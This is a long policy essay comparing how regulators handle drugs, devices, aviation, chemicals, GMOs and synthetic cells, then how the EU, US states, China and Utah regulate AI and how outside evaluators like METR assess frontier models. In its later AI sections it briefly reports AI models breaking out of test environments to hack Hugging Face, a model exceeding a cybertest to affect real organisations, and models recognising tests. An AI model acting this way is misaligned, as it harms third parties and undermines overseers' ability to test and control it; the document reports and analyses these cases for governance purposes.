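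Peltzman blamed the law for the whole gap between his prediction and what happened. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed to other possible causes. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors, and better safety tests might have raised costs even without a law. All of these would have affected Britain too, and Britain did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. Their figures imply the following research spending for each new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars:

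| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1966–70 | 26 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34 | 16 |

Between the first two periods, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British rise reflects every cause other than the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost. Their fuller statistical estimate was 2.3 times. The last row supports their conclusion, because the British cost more than doubled around the time Britain tightened its own law, while the American cost rose by about a third. The first row is the weak point because it rests on only two years of British data.

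So the 1962 law probably caused much, but not all, of the decline. How much patients lost depends on how good the missing drugs would have been. Peltzman relied on expert ratings that classed fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective, both before and after the law. The FDA reviewed products approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, nearly a third. Its review included combinations and variants as well as new ingredients, so the two figures measure different things, but it suggests that Peltzman underestimated how much the law helped.

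In 1992, Congress also tried to speed up approval by setting deadlines for the FDA in return for fees from companies. Mulligan cites a 2008 study by Philipson and others which found that patients gained a lot from this with very little loss of safety. But in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, warned that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could quadruple the size of the resulting errors. For the FDA, the penalty is mostly criticism from investors and patient groups.

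Some of the delay is hard to defend. A generic drug copies one that doctors have prescribed for years, and the law allowed 180 days to approve a generic, but in 2015 the median approval took 42 months. Mulligan reports that a generic sold for only 6% less than the original brand when it was the only one, and 48% less when there were two.

### Easing the rules on devices

The best recent evidence on when a regulator should loosen its rules comes from medical devices. American law sorts these into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as simple tubing, mostly only have to register. Class II devices usually have to be shown to resemble something already on sale, and Class III devices generally need clinical evidence. In a survey of mainly young firms, meeting these requirements cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

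In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lower regulatory class with similar ones it had left alone. When devices went from Class III to Class II, patents and new submissions rose by 140% to 315%, while serious injuries and malfunctions did not rise detectably. When devices went from Class II to Class I, innovation rose modestly, procedures using them became 32% cheaper, and serious adverse events fell.

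Rogers attributes the surprising fall in harm to liability. A company could defend itself in court by showing that it had met the FDA's Class II requirements. It lost this defence in Class I, so careless design became more expensive. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. This is close to what Shavell's theory predicts.

The percentages start from small numbers. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler notes that new devices rose by 2.3 a year from a base of 0.5 after a move from Class III to Class II. He calls the safety results of that move mixed and noisy, and finds that prices changed little.

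Rogers studied only established devices, and he argues that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device can fail, may raise the risk. His argument supports strict rules at first and lighter ones later, similar to the adjustable limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The adjustment can be very slow. The FDA took about a decade to reclassify daily-wear soft contact lenses.

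### Learning from air crashes

After an air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the cause and recommends changes. It cannot impose them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules. According to FAA background on its correspondence with the board, recipients of a recommendation must formally respond, saying what they will do and why. By 2019 the board had issued more than 14,900 recommendations across all forms of transport, and it reported that recipients had acted favourably on over 80% of them.

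Separating accident investigation from regulation is useful because investigators may need to criticise the regulator. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, the FAA let the model keep flying. A second crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and the two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved.

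Even so, the long-run record is extraordinary. MIT News' *Study* reports figures from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra on the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight:

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every decade. Barnett credits better technology, such as collision warnings, along with training and the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, and airlines would have wanted safer aircraft even without regulation, since crashes scare off customers.

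Differences between countries suggest that institutions matter. In 2018–22 the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the group of countries with the worst records than in the group with the best, though airlines everywhere can buy the same aircraft. The airline trade body IATA (2026) found that governments had completed only 63% of investigation reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 in line with their treaty obligations, and 19% in Africa. Poorer countries also have older airports and fewer inspectors, so missing reports cannot explain the whole gap in death rates.

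Learning from accidents can be slow even in the United States. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that some recommended safety improvements had been delayed for years because of cost or competing priorities. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. For well over a decade, the safety board had wanted aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. In July 2026 it was still pressing the House and Senate to reconcile their rival bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). In December the committees announced a deal that would require the equipment in crowded airspace, starting in 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

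Strict certification can also slow the replacement of harmful technology. Many small American aircraft still burn leaded fuel, long after cars stopped using it, partly because the FAA has to approve any replacement fuel for the engines that would burn it.

### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA authority over industrial chemicals, but let about 62,000 substances already on the market stay there. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome remedy. The EPA also needed some evidence of risk, or of heavy exposure, before it could order a company to run tests, and it often lacked that evidence.

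New chemicals got only slightly more scrutiny. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making one but did not have to test it first, and could go ahead if the EPA did nothing. GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data. It also found that the EPA had restricted just five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals in almost 30 years, including the family that contains freon, Midgley's refrigerant.

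The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos is a well-known failure. The agency spent about ten years preparing the ban and issued it in 1989. Two years later, a federal court overturned most of it, largely because the EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016 with support from both parties. The EPA now judges a chemical's risk without weighing the cost of restricting it, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can make it. In 2024 the EPA banned the one type of asbestos that American companies still imported and restricted four other chemicals, acting on as many chemicals in that year as in the law's first three decades. It has since delayed parts of some of those rules.

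The reformed law requires the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at any time and allows about three years for each. American companies use roughly 42,000 listed chemicals, so reviewing them all at that pace would take more than 6,000 years. The law's effectiveness therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right chemicals to evaluate. Horizon scanners face much the same problem, but the EPA has the advantage that the chemicals already exist.

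The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical substance a year to register it with safety data before selling it. The rule covers old substances as well as new ones. The last deadline for older substances passed in 2018, and companies have registered more than 20,000 substances.

This replaced a system with the same flaw as the American one. Since 1981, European companies had had to test new substances but not the roughly 100,000 already on the market, which made up more than 99% of the volume sold. The rule gave companies a reason to keep using old chemicals even when newer ones might have been safer.

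REACH has produced far more information, but it depends on companies to supply it. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment checked files on the chemicals sold in the largest volumes and reported in 2018 that about a third of the files broke the rules in some way. Restriction is slow too. By 2026 the EU had formally identified about 250 substances of very high concern, a little over 1% of those registered. A company that wants to keep selling or using the substances the EU then restricts most tightly has to apply for permission and examine the alternatives. Officials therefore compare one technology with its possible replacements, which is unusual under a sector rule.

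No study has measured REACH's effect on health as cleanly as Rogers measured the effect of device rules, because the diseases may take decades to appear and people are exposed to thousands of chemicals at once. Evidence on innovation is better. *Regulation and Innovation*, a review essay, finds consistent evidence that companies respond to environmental rules by inventing, but much less agreement on whether the inventions cover the cost of complying.

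### Genetically modified organisms

Governments wrote rules for genetically modified organisms before any known accident, so this regime does best on timing. American officials decided in 1986 that the products of genetic engineering did not need a separate law. The FDA would regulate food, the EPA would regulate plants that make pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture would regulate threats to crops, each under laws it already had. The principle was that a product's risks depend on what it is rather than how it was made.

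The European Union regulates genetically modified organisms according to how they were made. Its law covers organisms whose genes people have altered in ways that would not happen through mating or natural recombination. Anyone who wants to sell one must first have it assessed and approved, and food made from it must be labelled.

American farmers now grow genetically modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize, cotton and soybean land. In the EU, where governments also halted approvals for several years, farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. The European rules clearly changed behaviour, but it is hard to identify any harm they prevented, because Americans have eaten these crops for 30 years without any confirmed illness from the modification itself. Critics of the rules would call them the clearest case of regulators acting early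 and making the wrong decision.

The method-based definition also has a large exception. Since the mid-20th century, breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds and kept the plants with useful ones. European law treats these plants as ordinary crops because the technique has a long record of safe use. Gene editing made this exception difficult to defend. A breeder using CRISPR can make one chosen change, and when that change could also happen in nature, no laboratory test can determine how it arose.

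In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited organisms are genetically modified and do not qualify for the exception that lets plants with thousands of random mutations skip full approval. A plant with one deliberate change now needs full approval.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting plants from most of the rules if they have only a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. More heavily changed plants would still need approval. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025, which excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers from the exemption. The deal then needed formal adoption, and its rules apply only two years after they enter into force, so the 2018 ruling still governs gene-edited crops in late 2026.

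The American approach has also had problems. In practice, the Department of Agriculture decided which plants to review partly by whether developers had used genetic material from a plant pest, such as the bacterium that scientists often use to carry genes into plants. The department replaced this test in 2020, but a federal court struck down the new rule in December 2024, which restored the old one.

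### Products designed to escape the rules

Companies noticed these boundaries early. The legal scholar Dan Burk uses "perverse innovation" for inventions meant to avoid a rule while obeying its wording. The main example in *Perverse Innovation* (Burk 2015) is European seed companies, which switched from genetic engineering to radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar traits, including resistance to weedkillers. Breeders had to withdraw some of these crops because they contained too much of a natural toxin.

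The Scotts company used a gene gun, which shoots DNA into plant cells, to make a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass without any material from a plant pest. In 2011 the US Department of Agriculture agreed that the grass fell outside the definition in its rules.

Chemical companies do something similar when a rule names a substance. As pressure grew to stop using PFOA, a persistent chemical used to make non-stick coatings, manufacturers switched to closely related chemicals such as GenX, which turned out to have health risks too. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 such chemicals as a single group, which would make it much harder to switch to a near copy.

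Burk thinks closing loopholes one by one is probably futile, and suggests designing them so that companies that use them do something useful. Patent law already does this. A competitor may "invent around" a patent, but courts can treat an obvious swap for a patented part as infringement. Regulators could likewise refuse to exempt trivial changes. Written Description (2016), a blog on patent law, explains that this works only if real innovation costs the company less than complying only with the letter of the rule, lobbying or breaking the law.

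Suppose complying costs a company $10 million, a safer new product costs $6 million and a cosmetic change costs $1 million. The company will make the cosmetic change. If the regulator refuses to accept it, the safer product becomes the cheapest option, unless the company can win an exemption by spending less than $6 million on lobbying. But the regulator has to know roughly what each option costs, including the safer product, which nobody has invented yet. Burk concedes that it will be hard to predict where such innovation will happen and whether it will do any good.

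A company that designs around a definition is trying to keep the feature that worried regulators. This differs from the shift in research that followed tighter safety rules at UCLA, because a chemist who changes topic may end up doing safer or more dangerous work by chance.

### Why some regulators do better than others

The regulators that succeeded had legal powers they could use. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by refusing to approve it. The EPA had authority over far more products, but had to make a case against each existing one before it could restrict it. Which side has the burden of proof seems to matter more than how severe the penalties are.

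Expertise also helped when regulators had it themselves. Officials who know a field can tell when a device is mature enough for lighter rules, which would be harder for an office covering every technology. The 737 MAX shows the danger of a company holding most of the knowledge.

People learn from failures faster in aviation than in the other fields because a crash is sudden, public and usually traceable to a cause. Medicines come next. Thalidomide led doctors and governments to organise the reporting of suspected side effects, which can reveal problems too rare to show up in a trial of a few thousand patients. Chemical injuries develop slowly and are scattered, so there is rarely a single event to investigate.

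### Things that fit no regulator

Each of these laws begins with a definition, and some new technologies, such as synthetic cells, do not fit any of them. Scientists build synthetic cells from biological parts, and they range from tiny bubbles of chemicals that cannot reproduce to something close to a living microbe. *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* (Gillum, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States oversees them. University safety committees review early research, mostly under NIH guidelines that apply when an experiment uses certain kinds of genetic material. The FDA, the EPA or the Department of Agriculture may take over later, depending on what the product is for.

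Two cells that detect pollution in a river may go through different reviews if only one contains DNA, even when neither can reproduce, both would last equally long in the water, and the risk to the river is much the same. Non-reproducing cells also tend to count as low-risk, but a cell meant to clean up pollution has to survive outdoors for a long time to be useful.

Safety checks that look for known organisms or dangerous DNA sequences could also miss synthetic cells whose genetic material is unlike anything in the databases. Mirror bacteria would be an extreme case.

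A 2026 report from the US National Academies calls this a problem of timing rather than a gap in the law, because some agency will usually have authority by the time a product is ready. But researchers settle many of a synthetic cell's risky features while designing it, and the design may be expensive to change by the time the agency gets involved. The report proposes asking the same questions about every synthetic cell at every stage, first whether it contains genetic material and can reproduce, then how it will behave where people use it. Gillum and colleagues want university committees to adopt a basic set of such questions and add others about expected benefits.

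Shared questions would make reviews more consistent without a new regulator, but nobody would have to use them. Sector rules for AI face a similar difficulty because one general-purpose model can serve uses that have almost nothing in common, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026).

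## Is AI one technology to regulate, or many?

AI is harder to place than a synthetic cell because the word covers two kinds of system that regulators have to handle differently.

A task-specific system does one job. A bank, for example, might train one on old loans to predict which applicants will repay. It can test the system by holding back some of the loans and comparing the system's predictions for them with what happened. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of test has an obvious target, covers the bank's intended use, and gives the same result when someone else repeats it. Existing American law also covers the system, since it has prohibited discrimination in lending for about 50 years and applies whether a loan officer or a program turns the applicant down.

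Developers first train a general-purpose model to predict missing words in a vast amount of text. The model also learns to do things it wasn't specifically trained for, so it can write a children's story, draft a will, fix software or rank job applicants. No single set of correct answers covers all these tasks, so testers use exams and puzzles, and the results are often a poor guide to how the model will perform in a law firm. When a company adapts the model to its own business, the model's behaviour changes again.

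A bank regulator or a hospital inspector sees AI as one more product in a familiar field, while the few companies that train the largest models see it as a single product with millions of uses.

### Rules for uses or rules for models

Wang and colleagues think regulators should mostly control how AI is used. A rule for a model has to cover everything it produces, whether a story, a will or software, and these have little in common except the technology behind them. Legislators therefore tend to regulate that technology, usually by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training. As passed in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

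A threshold like this is easy to check, spares small companies, and applies before a model's release. But it is a crude measure of danger. Cheap bots can spread false stories with very little computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of the EU's threshold. A month later it released R1, which *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) says showed how much further training could improve a model's reasoning. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) adds that models also improve when they compute for longer before answering, which the size of the original training run doesn't capture. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but then officials have to judge how dangerous it is, which the threshold was supposed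 to make unnecessary.

The argument for regulating models is that rules about uses would address some harms too late or not at all. Liability law offers weak protection against these harms. Courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, so a telephone company is generally not liable for a crime planned by phone. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee few of its uses, and once another company has adapted the model, a court may struggle to determine whose changes caused the harm.

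Some harms involve no customer. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted on their own outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Nobody had deployed the models in a bank or a hospital, so no sector regulator was responsible for them.

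Wang and colleagues accept rules for the technology itself as a last resort, when rules about its uses are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs. AI that helps people make biological weapons might meet these conditions. Even then, they would also look for controls outside the model. Someone making a weapon has to turn an idea into a DNA sequence, the sequence into a living organism, and the organism into something they can grow, test and release. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders, and governments can license laboratories. These controls work only while the physical steps stay difficult, and AI might make them easier, for example by finding a recipe that needs no restricted materials.

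Rules about how AI is used suit most everyday harms, such as an unfair loan decision, because these harms have an identifiable victim and a regulator who knows the field. Rules for AI models themselves make most sense where harm could occur before a model is sold, or where no sector's regulator is responsible for it. But these are the harms that tests measure worst.

### Europe regulates both

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk for AI uses, from banned to minimal, and the law sets separate duties for general-purpose models.

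| Part of the law | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation; extra duties for systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Transparency | Chatbots must tell people that they are AI | August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Software that sorts CVs or scores exams | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
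| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Robot-assisted surgery | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

A ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent joined the first group in December 2026.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules only days before the first of them were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact for enforcement. Mondaq warned companies against reading the delay as a general pause.

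The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them later, largely in response to ChatGPT, yet they took effect before the rules for high-risk uses. Rules for models may be cruder, but they are quicker to set up. One office in Brussels can supervise the handful of companies that build the models, while the high-risk rules need agreed standards for many kinds of product and working authorities in every country.

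It is less clear whether they change behaviour. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent those formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards. Campaigners want it to move on to evaluations and, where necessary, fines. They also want the EU to verify what companies declare about their own models. Weak verification is also a problem in the EU's chemicals law.

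### American states and Washington

The United States has no general AI law, so federal agencies apply existing laws. By 2025, for example, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, under the same classes it uses for other devices. The main federal guide to managing AI risks is voluntary, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety.

States have written most of the new binding rules, and they disagree about what to regulate. According to Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?*, California's law focuses on models and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest developers. Colorado instead regulates how AI is used. From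 January 2027, a company that uses AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in education must tell the people affected. If it turns someone down, it must explain within 30 days what part the system played. People can ask for a human to review the decision, though only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

Colorado shows how hard it is to keep a broad rule. The state passed a stricter law in 2024, delayed it after industry complaints, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the original law, and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had tried to overturn a state AI law.

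Washington has resisted state AI rules but has not agreed on federal ones. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026) reports that states introduced more AI bills this year than last. The bills have become narrower, though. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, describes legislators focusing on issues such as how chatbots interact with children and how employers use AI.

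Two drafts in Congress would replace state AI laws with a federal standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House version that one safety group thought did too little about advanced AI. A September Senate draft goes further, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, a power like the FDA's over drugs. Congress had passed neither by late October.

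### China's rules by type of service

China has written separate rules for different kinds of AI service. Its internet regulator, sometimes jointly with other ministries, has issued measures on recommendation algorithms (in force from 2022), "deep synthesis" such as deepfakes (2023), chatbots and other generative AI offered to the public (2023), and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). In December 2025 it published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions.

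Each measure defines a service, so a new kind of service can fall outside the existing rules. China's deep synthesis rules appeared only days before ChatGPT, and officials soon decided they needed more. Because ministries can issue measures without waiting for a full law, the generative AI rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. This is a fast version of regulating one by one, helped by the fact that fewer people can object. The generative AI rules serve political control as well as safety, since they require generated content to respect "core socialist values". They exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a model that misbehaved during testing.

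Other countries have mixed these approaches. Britain relies on its existing regulators, South Korea has a comprehensive AI law, and Japan's 2025 law has no penalties for companies. Prabhakar and colleagues call each country's collection of laws, budgets and guidance its "portfolio", but they mean many instruments for one technology, not governing several technologies together.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

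Utah provides an example of a sector rule applied to AI. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's AI office can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test something. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health use AI to write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, for a subscription starting at $4.99 a month.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which the doctors' role shrinks in stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. From then on, doctors check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with the company running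 the pilot, lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. All other laws still apply, including those that let physically harmed patients seek compensation.

Even if the AI made no serious errors with 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%, because a system with that rate would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none. After 500 patients without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which may be good enough for skin creams but would be alarming for heart drugs.

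Doctors also make mistakes, so it is useful to compare the AI's mistakes with theirs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other. Companies also have to publish the results that justified moving to each new stage. This is close to what Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, which is a limit that officials raise as evidence comes in, with scale measured by the number of patients.

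An earlier, more contentious Utah pilot lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the state was still allowing the renewals in October. The board had the most medical knowledge but did not make the decision, which weakens one of the usual arguments for regulating sector by sector.

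The Nolla pilot is manageable because the state has limited the AI to one task, with a short list of possible answers and a doctor to compare it with. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss the same creams with anyone in Utah, but no such agreement covers those conversations because the licensing rule applies to prescribing.

### When AI speeds up other fields

Even a regulator who handled every use of AI perfectly would face another problem, because scientists use AI to invent other things. Three examples from 2026 show how much the speed of AI-assisted invention varies between fields.

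On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, the groups that maintain a widely used proof-checking program certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In September Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. A researcher who had worked in Copenhagen told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as his former team's unpublished work. In early October nobody yet knew what the system does, because finding out takes laboratory experiments.

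Also in September, Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a large final-stage trial of its drug for lung scarring, which it had found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The amount of research people can do grows by a few percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount AI systems can do has been growing more than twentyfold a year, as companies add chips and make models more efficient. Once the two are about equal, AI would do most of the world's research within a year or so, even if its growth then slowed considerably.

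They illustrate the danger by imagining that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years, while people still thought and negotiated at their normal speed. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. They expect engineered pathogens, swarms of armed drones, disputes over resources in space and questions about the rights of AI systems to arrive close together, along with new ways for a small group to seize power.

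Separate regulators can work at the same time, so a drug agency does not have to wait for the aviation agency. The overload would fall on the legislature, courts, and few expert advisers that they share. The EU's struggle to prepare 27 governments for a single AI law suggests there is little spare capacity. Two technologies may also interact in a way that neither regulator is responsible for, and regulators would have less time to notice.

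### What could slow it down

The main objection is that invention takes more than thinking. Drug companies have to wait to see whether patients get better. Solar panels became cheap as factories made more of them, and a better design would not have removed the need to build the factories. Data can also run short, because nobody can calculate a drug's rare side effects without records of people who have taken it. A lack of hands-on skill may also be a barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks and found that AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed the core set. Newer models might do better.

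MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow some fields, but think AI could choose better experiments and replace some with simulations. Xavier notes that OECD scenarios published in 2026 range from a plateau to faster progress by 2030, and that the OECD could not rule any out. The year's results in mathematics make a plateau seem less likely, though they are weak evidence about fields that depend on laboratories and factories.

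Bottlenecks do not necessarily make the world safer. Suppose that without AI, a dangerous technique would arrive in year 10 and a vaccine against it in year 12, with the vaccine's last five years spent on trials and manufacturing. If AI made research ten times faster but could not shorten those five years, the technique would arrive in year 1 and the vaccine nearly five years later, instead of two.

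| | Dangerous technique | Vaccine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years |
| With AI, if only the vaccine has five slow years | Year 1 | Year 5.7 | 4.7 years |
| With AI, if both have five slow years | Year 5.5 | Year 5.7 | 0.2 years |

With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the total risk during the gap rises from 2% to 4.6% in the second row and falls to 0.2% in the third. The result depends on whether defence or attack has the slower steps. Medicines have to pass trials before doctors can use them, while someone making a weapon can skip safety tests. A government could respond by testing and stockpiling vaccines before the danger appears, or by making the physical steps towards a weapon harder. Sector regulators control many of those steps, but nobody has asked most of them to compare how long defence and attack would take.

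## Which of the general tools work for AI?

To compare how fast AI helps defence and attack, somebody would need to be able to assess AI, forecast it and, if necessary, slow it down. People have tried all three, mostly since 2023, and some have also tried paying for safer kinds of AI.

### Who gets to look inside

The broadest assessment is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February. Xavier summarises its central problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in a poor rule, while one that waits for proof leaves people unprotected. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. The experts also found that companies' voluntary safety frameworks differ in what they cover and whether anyone can enforce them, and that there is little evidence of how well they work.

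Like the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the experts do not tell governments what to do. OTA had the most influence when politicians were about to make a specific decision. A report for every government at once is not timed to any one decision, so it is hard to trace any law to it.

National institutes test AI models directly. Companies give Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, versions that the public cannot use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report in August. It can publish unfavourable findings but cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

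METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI, has come closest to inspecting a company from the inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them.

In August, Anthropic argued that misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

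Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called its case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

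METR's access then improved. From 15 October, six of its staff could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publishing their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Three weeks later, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

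Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can do |
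|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published research | Inform governments |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies supply, some without safeguards | Publish its findings |
| METR in its October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Publish, if Anthropic did not object |
| METR since 15 October | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Publish conclusions, but not all the evidence |
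| EU AI Office | Information and models it demands by law | Restrict a model or fine its provider |

Critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no government agency behind it. It also lacks a legal right to information, which OTA had from government departments, and the power to require replies to its recommendations, which American accident investigators have.

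Better access would not solve everything, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature, because companies do not yet make claims precise enough for an auditor to check.

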